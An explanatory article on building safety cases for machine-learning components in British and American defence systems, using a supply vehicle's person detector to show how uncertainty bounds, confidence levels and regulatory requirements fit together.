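# Safety cases for defence AI systems and the use of uncertainty bounds as evidence

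## What a safety case and an uncertainty bound are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for contractors that engineers usually cite as Def Stan 00-056. The standard also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Almost all highly complex industries, especially those that run hazardous processes, are now regulated through safety cases, according to the Ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the procedure that British military project teams follow.

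Two parts of the definition are important for artificial intelligence (AI). First, the standard defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, rather than free from all harm, so a component that sometimes errs can still form part of a safe system. Second, the case covers one application in one environment. If the army moves the same equipment to another climate or uses it for another job, someone has to make the argument again.

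A safety case usually spans several documents. Its evidence can include test results, service history, analysis and expert judgement. A shorter safety case report summarises the case for the people who decide whether a project may proceed.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an army wants an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry supplies around a training area. A camera looks ahead, and a machine learning (ML) component, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote, picks out people in the vehicle's path. One strand of the safety case might run like this:

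- Claim: the detector misses at most one in 1,000 of the people the vehicle meets in the training area.
- Argument: a trial on the same tracks predicts the miss rate in use, because the testers drew the encounters at random from the conditions in which the vehicle will work.
- Evidence: the trial report, which records 3,000 separate encounters and no misses.

The claim is a statement that is either true or false. The evidence is a fact about the past, which alone cannot support a conclusion about next year's driving. Only the argument connects the evidence to the claim, so a reviewer will spend most of the time on the words "at random" and "the same tracks".

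Real cases contain hundreds of such strands, and engineers draw them as diagrams. Two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. It uses a rectangle for a goal (the claim), a parallelogram for a strategy (the argument) and a circle for a solution (a pointer to the evidence), with further shapes for context, assumptions and justifications. The safety consultancy Adelard developed the other, described in its *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Its main elements are the three in its name, and the argument can be left out where the reasoning is obvious. Both notations let a reader see what supports each claim and object to a particular box, but neither makes a bad argument good. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) explicitly warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish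 its truth.

### Hazards, risk and the conditions of use

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. In the example, the hazard is a vehicle moving towards a person the detector has missed, and the accident is the collision. A missed detection does not always create the hazard, since the vehicle may be standing still, and the hazard does not always lead to the accident, since the person may step aside. The safety case therefore has to set out the steps that connect a miss rate to a rate of deaths.

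Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. British defence safety work concentrates on risk to life. Under Def Stan 00-056, this covers death and injury, including psychological injury, but not damage to equipment or the environment that harms nobody.

How much risk to life is acceptable depends on the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test, which weighs a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The Ministry of Defence follows guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's civilian safety regulator, which sorts risks into three bands. For a broadly acceptable risk, it is enough to comply with current codes and established good practice. For a risk that is tolerable only if ALARP, the project must also show that the trouble, time and money needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An intolerable risk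 must be reduced, however much trouble, time or money that takes. A named risk owner makes the judgement and accepts the remaining risk; a contractor can only supply material to support the decision.

No single number is enough to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Even if the miss rate is below one in 1,000, the risk is probably not ALARP if a second sensor costing a few hundred pounds would halve that rate, and further testing of the first sensor would not change this.

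The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the AI is approved to operate. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, equates the approved ODD with the environment in which the AI has been shown to perform acceptably. For the supply vehicle, the ODD might be graded tracks, day or dusk, no fog, and speeds under 15 km/h. The ODD specifies which conditions may occur, but not how often each will occur. Engineers call the latter the operational profile, and the miss rate depends on it too. If a detector is weak at dusk, its miss rate will be higher in a unit that drives mostly in the evening than in one that drives mostly at noon, even though both stay inside the ODD.

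### What machine learning changes

For ordinary software, engineers start from a requirement on the whole system, derive what the software must do and then how it will do it, and write and test code for each item. A reviewer can trace a hazard down to particular lines of code and back up again. Much of the confidence in conventional safety-critical software rests on this traceability.

In ML the chain often breaks at the "how" stage, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936, and it is then hard to be sure that the software meets the requirements passed down to it. In the example, it breaks because nobody can write down what a person looks like in terms of pixel values. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes "pedestrian" as a concept that emerges from an image and cannot be found at the level of its pixels. So the developers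 collect labelled pictures as training data, and a training procedure uses them to adjust a very large number of numerical weights. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the British defence research laboratory, explains that training data partly express the requirements and that the algorithm will lack whatever the data lack. A reviewer who inspects the finished model finds weights, and no single weight corresponds to the requirement "detect a kneeling soldier".

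Conventional safety analysis looks for faults, such as a bug in the code or a broken part. An ML component can also produce a hazard when every part is working, because an unusual input exposes a weakness left by training. Burton and Herd follow the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 in calling the weakness a functional insufficiency and the input that exposes it a triggering condition. For example, low sun behind a person in camouflage could be a triggering condition. Engineers will know some of these conditions in advance, and the danger comes from the rest.

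Dstl distinguishes process-based confidence, which comes from how a team built a system, from product-based confidence, which comes from examining and testing the system itself. Once the chain of requirements breaks, much of the process-based confidence is lost, and developers have to rely more on measured performance. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, reaches much the same conclusion. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) advises developers to set clear performance targets for AI components and demonstrate them "to a level of confidence that is commensurate with the Risk" of failure. It also says that nobody can test a complex component in every foreseeable condition, and that such testing is no substitute for sound development. Most of the difficulty in assuring military AI comes from having to rely more on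 measured performance even though it is not sufficient evidence.

### Three things that "uncertainty" can mean

An uncertainty bound is a limit on an unknown quantity, stated with a confidence level and the assumptions it needs. For the supply vehicle, the bound is a miss rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, provided that the encounters were independent and typical of real use. The bound is meaningless if any of these elements is missing. For example, the same 3,000 encounters without a miss support a limit of about one in 4,300 at 50% confidence, one in 1,000 at 95%, and one in 650 at 99%, so a supplier who quotes only the limit can pick whichever figure looks best.

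That bound applies to the detector's failure probability per demand, which is the chance that it fails on one occasion when it is needed. This probability is an average over many uses in different conditions, so the bound is the same on a clear morning as on a murky evening.

Uncertainty can also mean a figure that a model attaches to a single output. The detector might mark a shape by the track as "person, 0.93". Other methods return a prediction set, a short list such as "person or deer" that should contain the true answer at a stated rate. JSP 936 recommends that models provide measures of uncertainty that their various users can understand, and these figures are the obvious candidates. They are useful during operation because the vehicle can slow down when the score is middling. A model is well calibrated if about 93% of the shapes it marks as "person, 0.93" are people, but Burton and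 Herd caution that a neural network's scores need not match its actual chance of being right.

A good bound on a detector's failure rate is little evidence of the quality of its scores, and vice versa. A detector that missed one person in 100,000 but gave everyone it found a score of 0.6 would have an excellent failure rate and useless scores. One that was right half the time and always reported 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but too unreliable to use on a vehicle.

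The remaining meaning is doubt about the argument itself. The testers may not have drawn the encounters at random, the trial report may contain an error, or the claim may leave out people lying down. Burton and Herd call this assurance uncertainty, and include doubt about whether the top claim is the right one and whether the argument will hold over time. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from the same concern, that confidence in an argument about an ML component has to change as the system operates. No formula applied to the trial data can measure this doubt, because someone has to accept the assumptions before applying the formula.

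Official documents do not always make clear which meaning of "uncertainty" they intend. For example, the Military Aviation Authority wants the safety case to "incorporate uncertainty around attempts at Risk quantification". The most natural reading covers both the bound on the failure rate and doubt about the argument, but a supplier could submit only model scores and believe it had met the requirement.

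### Chance and ignorance

These meanings rest on an older distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. Even if the army knew that the detector misses exactly one person in 1,000, it could not predict which one. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as the army not knowing whether the miss rate is one in 1,000 or one in 300. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not change the chance variation.

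Uncertainty that seems to come from chance can turn out to come partly from ignorance. For example, if the army finds that the misses cluster when the sun is low, it can act on that by changing the ODD.

More testing reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Burton and Herd distinguish four levels, which they take from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest is randomness in the world itself. The second is uncertainty that a probability can express, and statistical confidence intervals belong there. The third concerns how complete the relevant evidence is, and the fourth whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. Numbers work well for the lower two levels, but the upper two require judgement. A team can measure a detector's robustness with a precise confidence interval and still be unable to show that its samples were independent, or that what it measured has much to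 do with safety. Burton and Herd call the difference between the failure rate a team estimates and the one that occurs in operation the "assurance gap". They find it especially sensitive to uncertainty on the upper two levels, which a bound assumes has already been resolved.

Methods for building safety cases try to deal with both quantifiable and unquantifiable doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) outlines how one method, Assurance 2.0, does this. It uses theories that carry chance variation and lack of knowledge through a calculation. For doubts that can't be quantified, it adds defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a step in the argument or an item of evidence might be wrong.

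### What 95% confidence does and does not say

In the earlier example, the detector had no misses in 3,000 encounters. If its true miss rate were one in 1,000 or worse, that result would happen less than 5% of the time. "Below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence" means only that either the rate is lower than that or the result was unusually lucky. The 95% describes the method. If many teams ran trials like this one and computed a bound in the same way, no more than one bound in 20 would fall below the true rate.

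Even when the calculation behind the statement is correct, the probability that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 can be much lower than 95%. Suppose a procurement office tests 100 rival detectors. Of these, 95 miss slightly more than one person in 1,000 and the other five almost never miss, but the office does not know this. The five good detectors will complete the trial without a miss, and so, by luck, will about five of the other 95. About half of the detectors with a perfect record will therefore have a true miss rate above one in 1,000. To turn a confidence level into a probability that the claim is true, one also needs some view, from before the trial, of how good the detectors are likely to be.

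A team can also invalidate the bound without falsifying anything. If it retrains and retests the system until a run has no failures, and reports only that run, the 95% confidence level no longer holds, because each run was another chance to pass by luck.

In the example, the claim is that the detector finds at least 99.9% of people, and the 95% refers to how far the trial supports that claim, not how often the detector is right. The driver of a following vehicle can't use the 95% to judge how likely the next detection is to be correct, because the next encounter may be an easy one at noon or a hard one at dusk. The choice of 95% is a convention. The Military Aviation Authority gives no figure and says only that confidence should rise with the risk.

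Most important for a safety case, the 5% allows for only one source of error, chance variation in which encounters came up in the trial. It does not account for the difference in conditions if the trial is held in summer and the vehicle enters service in winter. Raising the confidence level to 99% would make the bound more cautious for summer conditions but would still not account for winter.

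## What British defence regulators ask to see

The supplier in the example now has to persuade people who did not run the trial to rely on its bound. In Britain, those people work for several bodies and apply several documents, some binding and some advisory. Under each document, a supplier needs evidence of how the AI performs, but that evidence alone is not enough.

### Who asks, who answers and who signs

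The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety across British defence and investigates accidents. It dates from April 2015 and, according to its *About us* page, draws its authority from a charter signed by the Defence Secretary. It has eight regulators. The Military Aviation Authority covers aircraft, the Defence Land Safety Regulator covers land equipment, the Defence Maritime Regulator covers ships, and the Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Safety Regulator covers explosives. The rest cover nuclear safety, fire, medical services and environmental protection. The project team for an uncrewed aircraft that carries a missile would probably answer to two regulators.

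The regulators issue both binding regulations and guidance. The Defence Safety Authority's *DLSR Regulations* (2026), which cover land equipment such as the supply vehicle, are mandatory. *The Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives Safety Regulator (DOSR)*, the Authority's page of notices on explosives, describes its regulators' advice as strongly recommended practice, which sets out what a project should achieve but not how. The burden of proof rests entirely on the project, so a regulator does not have to show that a detector is dangerous.

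The contractor has to supply most of what regulators ask for. Under Def Stan 00-056, which the Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts, the contractor produces a safety management plan, keeps an "information set" of all data that might be relevant to safety, and draws the evidence for the safety case from that set. The safety case report goes to the official responsible for buying the equipment, and a safety summary goes to the people who will operate it or build it into a larger system. A command summary sets out the equipment's assumptions and limitations for those accountable for it in service. If a bound on the miss rate comes from a summer trial, the command summary is the obvious place to say so.

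Only an "accountable person", the standard's term for the risk owner, may judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). One is responsible during procurement, and another assesses safety again for the unit that will use the equipment. In military flying, an Aviation Duty Holder or an Accountable Manager (Military Flying) makes the decision.

The contractor appoints a safety auditor from outside the teams under audit to check that they are following the safety management plan. The Ministry may also appoint an independent safety auditor, who can question whether the plan itself was appropriate. The contractor must give the independent auditor reasonable access to the information set and warn the Ministry early if something such as a foreign export control prevents this. For an ML component, access to the trial data is important because an auditor cannot recompute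 the uncertainty bound from the trial report alone.

British defence safety documents differ in how binding they are. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) are internal rules for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. JSP 815, the Defence Safety Management System, sets the framework under which the Ministry reduces every identified risk to life until it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). JSP 376 is the Ministry's safety policy for acquisition, and JSP 936 covers AI. Defence standards bind a contractor because its contract cites them. The Ministry can tailor a standard by removing clauses that do not fit the job. A contractor may propose such changes, but the Ministry has to agree to them. Notices from the Military Aviation Authority are advisory.

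### Estimates and evidence under Def Stan 00-056

The current wording of Def Stan 00-056 Part 1 dates from Issue 8 (October 2023). The main change was that the Ministry of Defence replaced every "should" with "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. The contractor has to comply with every clause unless the contract removes it.

The contractor must identify every failure mode that might contribute to a hazard, estimate how likely each one is, and justify the units of the estimate. The units matter for an ML component because a camera takes many images during one encounter, and the detector can miss a person in several of them and still find the person in time to stop. Misses per image, per encounter and per hour of driving are therefore quite different numbers. The trial in the example supports a bound only on misses per encounter.

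Where it is not practicable to quantify the likelihood of a failure mode, the contractor must use a qualitative estimate. To use a qualitative estimate for the risk of an accident, the contractor must also justify it, obtain the Ministry's agreement and assume a reasonable worst case.

For the supply vehicle, these rules would probably lead to a mixture of measurement and judgement. A supplier could hardly argue that counting a detector's misses is impracticable. It is much harder to measure how often a person the detector misses will fail to step aside, and a reasoned judgement may be more honest than an invented fraction. Because the accident risk depends on both, it remains partly a matter of judgement even if the miss rate has a tight statistical bound.

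The standard is stricter when the design relies on a component as a safety control, as the vehicle relies on its detector. The contractor must then set either a maximum probability of failure or a minimum level of "design integrity", which describes how rigorous the development process was.

The contractor must record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind all estimates, whatever their form, so that someone else can reconstruct the results. For a bound, this record should include the rule for what counts as an encounter and the results of earlier test runs. Keeping only the best run would invalidate the bound, as explained above, and would probably breach this clause too.

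The safety case needs objective evidence where practicable, and the evidence has to be diverse, so that an error or uncertainty in one item does not undermine the whole argument. A trial with a statistical bound is objective, but it is only one item. Repeating it on the same tracks in the same month adds little diversity, because if the tracks are untypical, both results are wrong for the same reason. An analysis of how the camera responds to low light would be more useful, since it does not depend on the choice of tracks.

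Contractors must also carry out engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, which is evidence that the system might not meet its safety requirements. A random trial is not very good at finding such evidence. If a dangerous condition occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a trial of 3,000 has only about a one in four chance of including it. The contractor therefore needs to search deliberately for hard cases as well as running the trial. Incidents in service and changes in the operating environment can also provide counter-evidence. Autonomous systems sometimes behave unexpectedly because of how they work, and someone then has to analyse the behaviour and decide whether it is unsafe.

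Machine learning (ML) appears only in a few notes. Contractors normally have to trace each safety requirement to its source and show that the design meets it, but the Ministry of Defence accepts that they may be unable to trace a requirement through to the implementation of an ML component. In that case they must preserve the intent of the requirement, explain their approach in the safety management plan, and provide "alternative arguments" that keep the hazard log valid. The hazard log is the running record of hazards, their causes and their controls.

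The notes do not specify what an adequate alternative argument would be. Measured performance with an uncertainty bound is the obvious candidate, but it does not fit the hazard log well, because the log might list "fails to detect a kneeling person" and "fails to detect a person against low sun" as separate causes. An overall miss rate below one in 1,000 does not show that the developers have controlled either cause, since both could be rare in the trial and common in a particular exercise. A contractor would need separate results for each cause, or some other control, such as a speed limit at dusk.

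The remaining notes concern data. Large and fast-changing data sets make the information set hard to preserve, so the contractor and the Ministry should plan early how to preserve it. The command summary matters more when an AI component passes probabilities to another system.

### Software and the limits of testing

Def Stan 00-055, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers software and programmable hardware. The Defence Safety Authority's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for weapons and explosives, lists the standard's six safety objectives in full. The first four are conventional: to define the safety requirements, preserve their intent as engineers break them down, demonstrate that the software meets them, and find and mitigate hazardous behaviour. The fifth requires confidence in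 all this to be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. The sixth is to address the safety consequences of software that adapts.

The standard does not prescribe a development process. The contractor proposes a published civil standard, and the accountable person agrees to it. The Ministry has already worked out how to apply IEC 61508 for industrial control systems, DO-178 for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronics. A contractor who prefers another standard needs an independent evaluation of the proposal. These three standards were developed for conventional code and circuits, so the supplier of an ML component will probably have to propose something further.

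In its explosives code, the Defence Safety Authority is sceptical about testing software. A bug causes the same failure whenever certain conditions arise, unlike a switch, which wears out at random. A test can reveal the bug only by creating those conditions, and most programs are too complex to test completely. The Authority concludes that a rigorous development process is the only viable way to mitigate hazards from bugs, and that more severe hazards need more rigour.

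This is a good argument against treating a clean test record as proof that software has no faults, but it is less effective against a bound on a failure rate. The supplier can concede that the detector has weaknesses and that each one always produces a miss under the same conditions. The bound limits how often those conditions arise in use, provided that the trial resembled use. The code's remedy also fits ML less well than it fits ordinary software, because careful programming does not remove a weakness that came from the training data, so the supplier also needs to collect and label data rigorously.

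The Defence Safety Authority's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2024), an August 2024 version of the code, printed the explosives regulation that the code supports. That regulation required the rigour of software development to match the software's contribution to the hazard. The February 2026 version omits the regulation's text but still provides for an evaluation of compliance with it. A body independent of the designers and expert in software safety must carry out the evaluation.

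### Data and testing under JSP 936

JSP 936 Part 1 applies to every defence project that includes AI. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. The Ministry of Defence admits in the cover note that many of the supporting tools are unfinished and that the directive describes an "ideal end state". A team that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the resulting risk and plan how to comply.

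The directive gives more detail than Def Stan 00-056 on what should replace traceability. Where developers cannot break a requirement down into detailed software requirements, they must demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the original requirement's intent. The requirements must also describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. This is close to requiring an operational profile, and it gives a reviewer grounds to ask what mix of conditions a bound assumes.

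Developers must keep three sets of data apart. They use training data to build the model and test data to decide when it is good enough. A separate team then uses verification data to check the result. This separation is essential for an uncertainty bound, because the test data are no longer a fair sample once developers have repeatedly adjusted the model to do well on them.

Suppliers must keep the three sets separate, but collecting them separately is only recommended. A supplier may therefore make one collection of images and divide it into three. The verification team would then have images that were not used to develop the model, but if all the images were taken in summer, none of the sets would provide evidence about winter. Separate collection provides much stronger evidence, and a buyer who wants it should probably require it in the contract.

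The Ministry of Defence also recommends that verification data span the whole operational design domain (ODD) and include edge cases inside, on and beyond its boundary. This helps find weaknesses but distorts measured failure rates. Suppose that a detector misses one person in 200 at dusk and one in 5,000 by day, and that 5% of real encounters happen at dusk. Its miss rate in use is then about one in 2,300. If dusk makes up 30% of the verification data, the measured rate will be about one in 610. A data set with too few difficult cases would understate the miss rate, which is more dangerous. A supplier needs either a second, representative sample or a calculation that corrects for the difference.

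Testing must cover the ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases. Developers must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the ODD. Fog is outside the supply vehicle's ODD, so the supplier would need to show that the vehicle recognises fog and stops, not that it has a low miss rate in fog. A bound calculated from clear-weather encounters is not evidence that the vehicle does this.

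Assurance has to cover any reasonably foreseeable departure from the ODD, which in defence may include hostile action. The bound assumes typical encounters, and an enemy can break that assumption by learning that the detector is weak against low sun and approaching from that direction. The failure rate could then be far above the bound even though every hour of driving was within the ODD.

The directive's recommendation that uncertainty measures be understandable is quite weak. It allows different views for different users but doesn't require the measures to be accurate, so a buyer who wants calibrated scores has to ask for them separately.

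Developers must demonstrate the AI's performance again after a substantial change to its host system, such as a new processor or operating system. If they retrain the model, they must test its old behaviour as well as the new. Once the AI is in service, its users must monitor its performance and check whether conditions remain within its operational design domain (ODD).

The Ministry of Defence recommends a level of confidence matched to the acceptable ethical, safety, security and mission risk. It uses the term "assurance risk" for the risk that comes from weaknesses in the assurance process, such as imprecise requirements or unpredictable behaviour. If the assurance risk is too high, the project must not adopt AI. The Ministry can therefore accept a supplier's miss rate and still reject the system because nobody can assure it well enough.

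The Ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No later edition was public in early December 2026.

### The Military Aviation Authority's notice

The Military Aviation Authority's October 2025 notice on AI comes closer than the other documents to requiring an uncertainty bound. Developers have to demonstrate performance targets with a confidence that matches the risk, and those targets "must be clearly defined for the operating context", so a figure from another role or climate would not be enough. Where the AI replaces software or a human decision, the existing performance target may still apply, and the developer may be able to argue that the new system is at least equivalent.

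The "must" is less binding than it sounds, because the Military Aviation Authority describes its notices as administrative and says they "do not constitute Regulatory requirements" (*MAA regulatory notices (RN)*, 2014). Its practical force comes from the approval process. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, through which the Authority agrees the approach to assuring the AI. Air traffic management equipment has a similar procedure. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need certification, the Authority adjusts its scrutiny to the risk to life and recommends early discussion. An applicant without performance targets would probably struggle in any of these discussions.

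The Authority also wants the safety case to reflect the uncertainty in its risk figures, because the weak link between low-level requirements and tests may create risks that are difficult to quantify. A bound on one component covers only part of this uncertainty. Suppose that a unit's supply vehicles meet 2,000 people a year, that one miss in 50 leads to a collision, and that one collision in ten is fatal. With a miss rate of one in 1,000, the unit should expect one death in 250 years. If one miss in ten leads to a collision, it should expect one in 50 years. Only the miss rate has a statistical bound, so a safety case that gave only that bound would leave out most of the uncertainty, including this fivefold difference.

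According to the notice, testing cannot cover every foreseeable condition or replace development assurance. This applies to conventional complex software as well as to AI, but AI also lacks a settled standard for development assurance. The Military Aviation Authority suggests several sources, including guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the AMLAS method from the University of York, and a standard that two industry bodies are still writing, but it does not endorse any of them as sufficient. An applicant that cannot show compliance because no suitable standard exists should gather evidence from trials, tests and analysis, and monitor continually for counter-evidence.

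The design recommendations follow from these difficulties. Early applications should use suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets, and the model should then remain fixed while in use within a defined ODD. A statistical bound also requires a fixed model, because a trial measures only one version. If the model keeps learning in service, the bound no longer describes it. The Authority warns that adaptive systems would bring significant certification challenges. For uncrewed aircraft outside certification, it expects such systems to leave an assurance deficit, which developers may have to make up for with manual overrides, "kill" switches or limits on operation.

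Designers can also make the system depend less on the AI. The Authority suggests safety monitors, built by traditional methods, that limit what the whole system can do. On the supply vehicle, the monitor could be a simple radar that stops the vehicle for any large object ahead. The detector's misses would then cause fewer accidents, so the project team could probably justify a less demanding target for it. The supplier could also assure most of the radar logic in the conventional way. I expect this would often be a cheaper route to approval than a very large trial, but the project team would still have to show that the radar and the camera do not fail in the same conditions.

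The Military Aviation Authority's first notice on the subject, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), covered safety-critical systems with a direct influence on flight path, propulsion or safety features. The 2025 notice covers safety-related systems with any such influence, and adds specific advice on uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. Under the 2024 notice, developers had to show "appropriate levels of reliability and robustness", including fail-safe modes, in line with the severity of each failure. It did not mention performance targets, confidence or uncertainty in risk figures.

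The Military Aviation Authority also changed its explanation of the problem. In 2024 it blamed the "inherently non-deterministic nature" of AI, which was not a very good diagnosis because a fixed neural network can give the same output every time it receives the same input. The 2025 notice puts more weight on low-level requirements and how to verify them. Where standards were missing, the 2024 notice relied on rigorous trials, testing and evaluation. The 2025 notice adds monitoring in service and the warning about development assurance. In 2024 the Authority promised to deliver a comprehensive suite of standards with industry, but in 2025 it referred more cautiously to developing "timely regulatory pathways". The 2025 notice was still on the Authority's list in late August 2026, with no newer notice on AI.

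### What the missing confidence level leaves to negotiation

No confidence level appears in the risk and evidence clauses of Def Stan 00-056, in the verification and assurance chapters of JSP 936, or in either aviation notice. This is defensible, because a single level would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. The Ministry of Defence also argues that AI technologies and development methods vary too much for it to prescribe how to resolve the differences between AI and conventional software. But without a set level, two projects with similar risks can end up with different standards of proof, depending on who negotiated them.

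The parties first have to agree on what "confidence" means. In the 2025 aviation notice it applies to a performance target, so it is natural to read it statistically. In Def Stan 00-055 it applies to all the safety objectives, and a contractor could provide it largely through a rigorous process. A supplier and a regulator could both accept the phrase "commensurate with the risk" while one expects a 95% bound and the other expects a set of design reviews.

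If they do mean a statistical bound, they have to set the target and the confidence level together, since neither is much use without the other. A higher confidence level also raises the cost of testing. To support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, the supplier would need about 4,600 encounters without a miss at 99% confidence, compared with about 3,000 at 95%. The contract should also define an encounter and a miss, state the mix of conditions, and say what happens after a failed trial.

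All this is best done before the contract is signed. The Defence Safety Authority says that agreeing the extent and depth of safety evidence is one of the two software requirements projects most often overlook before a contract, and warns that the evidence is likely to be poor or missing when they do. Under Def Stan 00-056, the safety management plan contains the criteria for evaluating risks, so it is a sensible place to record the agreed figures. For a certified aircraft, they can go in the review item.

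There may be less time for such discussions in future. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a three-month fast lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment, which the Ministry of Defence opened in April 2026. The rules may also change. In February 2026 the Ministry called for evidence for its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026). The review's stated aim is a regulatory environment that is as permissive and simple as possible, while recognising that safety is imperative. Contractors working with new technology already have to follow changes in the rules throughout development, and may have to agree any resulting product changes with the Ministry.

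## What the United States and other allies ask to see

An American supplier could get the same vehicle into service without writing a safety case, because the United States splits the decision between several processes. Engineers list the hazards and rate each one's risk, and an official accepts whatever risk remains. Test organisations separately report whether the equipment works in realistic conditions. The Army also decides whether equipment is ready for soldiers to use, a process called materiel release. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) outlined how one Army safety office was adapting this process to AI.

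Nobody has to combine the results into one argument that the vehicle is safe. A bound on the detector's miss rate would therefore appear as a figure in a risk rating or test report, and the official relying on it might never see a justification for its assumptions.

### Rating risks under MIL-STD-882E

Most American safety work follows the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the counterpart to Def Stan 00-056. The contractor and the government's program manager identify hazards, rate their risks, choose measures to reduce them and check that the measures work. They record this in a hazard tracking system that both can consult. The government also keeps rights to the related test data, so its reviewers should be able to recompute a bound from the trial records.

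The standard has four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, cause irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cost at least $100,000 or cause an injury that leads to lost work days, and negligible ones fall below that. Unlike the British rules on risk to life, the American standard also counts damage to property, so a crash that destroys a $10 million vehicle is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt.

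There are five levels of probability, plus a sixth for hazards that the designers have eliminated. Each combination of severity and probability has a risk level:

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
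| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The ranges come from an appendix that is guidance only, and a project may define its own but must document them. The highest probability in the "remote" level is 1,000 times the lowest, so a supplier could make an accident hundreds of times less likely without changing its rating.

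The ranges also depend on the unit of exposure, which the project chooses. The appendix suggests flight hours, miles driven, missile firings or the life of one item, among others. The same vehicle, with the same evidence, can therefore receive different risk ratings. If the supply vehicle from the previous section has a miss rate of one in 1,000, one miss in 50 leads to a collision and one collision in ten is fatal, the chance of a death is one in 500,000 per encounter. That probability is rated remote and the risk serious. If the vehicle meets one person every four miles, the chance is one in two million per mile, which is rated improbable, and the risk is medium. If it meets 4,000 people over its working life, the chance is about one in 125 per vehicle, which is rated occasional, and the risk is high.

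Under the standard, representative numerical data are preferable to qualitative judgement where such data exist. But its instructions for rating a risk do not specify whether to use the best estimate or an upper confidence bound. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the simplest estimate of the miss rate is zero, which would put a fatal collision in the "improbable" category. The 95% upper bound is one in 1,000, which would put it in the more likely "remote" category and raise the risk from medium to serious. A buyer who wants the upper bound used should specify this in the contract, along with the unit of exposure.

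### Who accepts the risk

The higher the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, the program manager can accept low and medium risks. Accepting a serious risk requires someone at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects. Accepting a high risk requires the component acquisition executive, who heads procurement for an armed service or agency, or the Defense Acquisition Executive, who heads it for the whole department. In the vehicle example, measuring risk per mile instead of per vehicle would move the decision from the head of procurement to the project's manager.

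A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Risks must be accepted before the equipment exposes people to the hazard, so a project may need one decision for a trial and another for entry into service. The instruction was still on the Department's website in November 2025, but some titles have changed since. The Air Force renamed its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" from July 2026, according to the contracting site AFACPO.

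Under the American standard, projects should reduce risks to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". This is probably easier to satisfy than the British ALARP test. The standard does rank the types of measure, from removing the hazard by design down to signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, projects should avoid relying on that last group alone, so an order telling soldiers to keep off the track would not be enough for the supply vehicle.

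The closest equivalent to a British safety case report is the safety assessment report, which the contractor writes only if the contract calls for it. It lists the hazards, the remaining risks, the results of tests and analyses and the precautions users must take, and it can end with a statement on whether the system is ready to operate. Unlike the British report, it doesn't have to explain why the evidence supports that statement. For example, the contractor could report the 3,000 encounters without explaining how the testers chose them.

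### Software control and level of rigour

For software, the Department of Defense has engineers combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. It does not rely on severity and probability alone, because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and impossible to base on historical data.

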